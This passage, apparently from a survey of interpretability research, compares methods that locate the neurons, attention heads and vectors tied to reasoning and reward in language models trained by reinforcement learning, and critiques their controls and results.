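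The value neurons seem to matter for the output. Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of them in one layer at a time of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning. The model originally solved 75.2% of MATH-500, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards, in per cent. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | From a probe trained on next-token prediction | Largest weights | Wanda |
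|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

These drops are very large compared with the random control. The next-token probe is also a good control, because Xu and colleagues selected its coordinates by the same procedure and changed only what the probe had to predict. In layer 2, they also tested coordinates and weights known for unusually large values or effects. The largest accuracy drop from these was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

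It is unclear whether the neurons serve reasoning in particular. Zeroing those in layer 2 also cut accuracy by 40.2 points on GSM8K and by 16.0 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward, but a long solution also has more chances for error than a short answer. If the ablation ruined one token in a thousand, it would spoil 39% of 500-token solutions and only 1% of ten-token answers. Asking the ablated model to copy out a long passage would help distinguish the two explanations, because copying takes many tokens and little reasoning.

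Xu and colleagues describe the intervention results as preliminary. They haven't established whether probes trained on different rollouts would select the same neurons, or how much the neurons overlap with coordinates with large values. They also haven't tested whether strengthening the neurons produces more right answers, which is the main test Li and colleagues used for IPG. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

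The neurons' locations are fairly stable across related models. Two models that other groups trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning each shared about 16 of their 36 value neurons with the original, while random sets would share fewer than one. So at least part of what the probe detects was there before that training. The transfer of IPG's coordinates between models with the same starting weights also suggests this.

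### Scoring each step from inside the model

Xu and colleagues also look for coordinates that reflect a change in the chance of success. They split a solution into paragraphs and estimate the step-level credit of each one, as described in the last section, by having the model finish the solution several times from each paragraph break. They then train a second probe to predict this credit from the paragraph's activations and prune it, as before, to a small set of coordinates. They call these coordinates dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal when a reward is larger or smaller than expected.

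The training and evaluation data included only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Even for these paragraphs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. In published examples, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of one model rises sharply when the model finds a key step and drops when it makes an error, but the average correlation suggests that such clear cases are not typical.

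A weak predictor can still be useful. Each model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, the probe rated them, and the model continued from the highest-rated one. Average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random and 67.3% when they were chosen by the model's own estimate of whether they were right. The probe's ratings evidently help identify good steps. But the gain comes from selecting text that the unmodified model wrote, so it isn't evidence that the dopamine neurons produce those steps.

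Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, use internal signals of this kind in training. Their Attention Process Reward Model is a network of about 46 million parameters that reads the final layer's vectors and the attention weights of the last few layers, then gives the whole solution one score. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same question, one right and one wrong, so difficulty cancels out as it does in IPG. With scores $s^+$ and $s^-$, the loss for a pair is

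$$\max\big(0,\;0.2-(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the right solution scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. If the right solution scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.1. A second loss trains the network to give a lower score when the attention weights are scrambled.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the network ranked 78.55% of pairs correctly with the true attention weights and 62.54% with shuffled ones. Han and colleagues take this drop as evidence that attention patterns carry information about the reasoning. Another of their tests weakens that evidence. When the network was trained without the second loss, which penalises scrambled attention, it ranked 76.43% of pairs correctly with the true weights and 76.16% with shuffled ones. It did the task almost as well while barely relying on attention, so most of the drop in the first test comes from the second loss.

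During reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues subtract the group's average score from each rollout's score and add the result to that rollout's advantage. For the same small model, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 52.62% to 55.97%, averaged over four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose less, from 33.36% to 34.80%.

The network doesn't identify any particular component, because it first averages the attention weights over all heads in the layers it reads, which removes any record of which head produced a pattern. Han and colleagues have a better training signal if it keeps working, but a researcher looking for responsible heads would have to keep the heads separate.

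### Letting the reward choose

IPG estimates how reward would change if a component changed. Another approach is to add adjustable settings to the model and tune them with reinforcement learning. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) does this for the key-value cache, the memory that lets attention heads read earlier tokens without recomputing them. Its method, RLKV, trains a setting for each head that controls how much of the cache the head uses, balancing memory use against reasoning quality. The heads that keep their share of the cache after this training are the ones that reasoning depends on.

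RLKV reduced the cache by 20% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and made generation up to 2.06 times as fast. The heads it selected differed from retrieval heads, which fetch particular facts from earlier text. The selected ones seem instead to keep a long chain of reasoning consistent. Because RLKV varies each head's access to earlier tokens, it tests the influence through attention that IPG's printed formula leaves out. But it could miss vital heads that need only the last few tokens.

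*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies what reinforcement learning changes when it improves a model's reasoning. It trains one vector and adds it to the residual stream at a single layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. At many different layers, one such vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from training all the weights. The vectors also worked in related models.

If a vector in any of many layers can produce much of the same improvement, success at one layer doesn't show that reasoning is located there. The vectors also don't seem to be versions of one another. When an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it points in a direction almost unrelated to the vector trained there, and the last layer's vector works by a different mechanism from those in earlier layers. This is a reason for caution about both IPG and COMPASS. An intervention can show that a component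 is a good place to change the answer even if the original model gets its right answers mainly by other means.

### Sending rewards to inserted vectors

The closest relative of IPG is a method for improving answers. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, insert a few extra vectors between the question and the solution at one layer of a frozen model. The model writes a solution, a reward model grades it, and the program adjusts the vectors to raise the reward, then repeats. For an inserted vector $z_i$, the gradient is

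$$\nabla_{z_i}J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_{z_i}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient from earlier sections, with inserted vectors in place of the model's own activations. Every token of the solution can attend to the inserted vectors, so the sum includes each vector's effect on all later tokens. IPG's two published expressions differ on this effect.

Averaged over five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, GradCuit reached 64.5%, which is 6.6 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting. Yu, Shen and colleagues also replaced the gradient with random directions. For three of the models with one answer format, the results average as follows:

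| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 55.9 |
| GradCuit with random directions | 60.6 |
| GradCuit with reward gradients | 64.0 |

More than half of the improvement remains when the directions are random and contain no information about the reward. In a separate test on all five models, inserting vectors without updating them raised accuracy only from 60.5% to 62.0%, so most of the benefit of the random version probably comes from changing the vectors repeatedly. If the program keeps a solution that the reward model scores highly, random changes would work by generating several attempts from which the program picks a good one. The gradient adds another 3.4 points in the first comparison, and only this gain supports the policy gradient as a guide to what raises the reward.

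The inserted vectors aren't parts of the original model, so GradCuit doesn't explain how the model reached its first answer. The paper does measure which words respond most to the vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities of connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" had the largest gradients. The paper concludes that the vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one step to the next. But the measurement leaves out the reward, and such words are often easy to replace. High sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a word helped the answer, just as the large probability shifts at "Wait" and "Therefore" in the last section didn't.

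### Finding heads first and checking answers later

Some studies select heads without using correctness and bring it in only as a test. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, set each of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to zero in turn. They measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text, first on 50 olympiad-style problems and then on 50 simple sums. If the loss rises by $\Delta_r$ on the hard problems and $\Delta_t$ on the sums, the head's score is

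$$\Delta_r-0.5\,\Delta_t$$

A head with increases of 0.10 on both scores 0.05, and a head with increases of 0.08 and 0.02 scores 0.07. The second head ranks higher, although removing it does less damage, because its damage is more specific to hard problems. The subtraction matters because the two increases have a correlation of about 0.75 across heads. The same 47 heads appeared in the results of all three rounds, which used different problems. Chen and colleagues dropped one of these heads because its score was almost five times the next highest, which suggested that the whole network depends on it.

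The loss measures how well the model predicts the given text, so a head could rank highly because it handles the notation of olympiad problems. Chen and colleagues call the remaining 46 heads "reasoning-sensitive" and don't claim to have verified a causal pathway.

CircuitLens uses the heads to choose training problems. For each problem, it finds each head's largest output at any token and averages these over the 46 heads. This average grew with the length of the problem (a correlation of 0.57), as expected, since the largest of 200 values tends to exceed the largest of 50. To correct for this, CircuitLens fits the average to the logarithm of the length and keeps only the residual, which reduced the correlation with length to 0.01. It applies this correction when ranking problems, but not when selecting heads. IPG adds up contributions over tokens, so length can distort its scores too, and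 a similar correction might help.

The training results don't show that these heads are better than random ones for choosing training problems. Chen and colleagues tested whether problems that activate the heads strongly make the best training material, but the lowest-scoring tenth of problems worked better. Training on it gave 85.81% on GSM8K, compared with 84.26% for the highest-scoring tenth and 83.82% for randomly chosen problems. Training on the highest-scoring tenth according to 46 random heads gave 85.65%. Chen and colleagues argue that the random heads gave less consistent results, with a standard deviation of 2.72 points across training runs compared with 0.64 for the highest-scoring tenth under the original heads. But the lowest-scoring tenth, on which their main claim rests, had a standard deviation of 2.48 points, almost as high as that of the random heads.

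Bogdan and colleagues, whose sentence resampling was described in the last section, select attention heads by how concentrated their attention is. They reasoned that if a few sentences guide a whole solution, some heads should attend to them repeatedly. For each head in the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of these amounts, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. For example, a head that concentrates on three of 100 sentences has a higher kurtosis than one that spreads its attention evenly over all of them. They call heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

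The same heads act as receiver heads fairly consistently across problems. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 most selective heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although the figure was already 0.45 for randomly selected heads. These selective heads attended most to sentences that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, and very little to calculations.

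Bogdan and colleagues measure correctness when they ablate the heads. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, so receiver heads do contribute to the answers. Their link to particular sentences is weaker, since the attention a sentence received from them correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling.

### How the methods compare

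Some methods use correctness to select components, while others use it only to test them. The methods also differ in whether the test changes the selected components themselves. Their effect sizes aren't comparable because the results come from different models, prompts and layers.

| Method | Signal used for selection | Unit | Test by intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPG, Li and colleagues | Advantage-weighted gradients, averaged along a path | Coordinates and sparse features | Strengthen or zero the selection | Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K: 82.41% to 84.61%, and 82.86% with random coordinates |
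| COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues | Difference between right and wrong answers, and its effect on the first token | Attention heads | Steer the heads, with random heads, random directions and reversal as controls | Llama on MATH-500: 40.8% to 45.0%, and 41.1% with random heads |
| Value neurons, Xu and colleagues | Weights of a probe that predicts success | Coordinates | Zero 1% of a layer | Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500: 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0% |
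| Dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues | Weights of a probe that predicts changes in the chance of success | Coordinates | None on the neurons themselves; the probe selects paragraphs | 72.3% on MATH-500, and 66.1% with random selection |
| Attention Process Reward Model, Han and colleagues | Ranking of right above wrong solutions | Whole solution | None on single components; the score guides training | Solved at least once in eight attempts: 52.62% to 55.97% |
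| RLKV, *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* | Reasoning quality under limited memory | Attention heads | Restrict each head's cache | 20% to 60% less cache with little loss of accuracy |
| Trained vectors, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Training on the task | One added direction per model | Add the vector at one layer | Many layers recover much of the gain from full training |
| GradCuit, Yu, Shen and colleagues | Reward-weighted gradients | Inserted vectors | Update the vectors, with random directions as a control | Three models: 55.9% to 64.0%, and 60.6% with random directions |
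| CircuitLens, Chen and colleagues | Extra loss on hard problems compared with simple sums | Attention heads | Zero each head and measure the loss | 46 heads, but random heads select training problems about as well |
| Receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues | Concentration of attention on a few sentences | Attention heads | Ablate the heads and measure accuracy | A larger fall in accuracy than with random heads |
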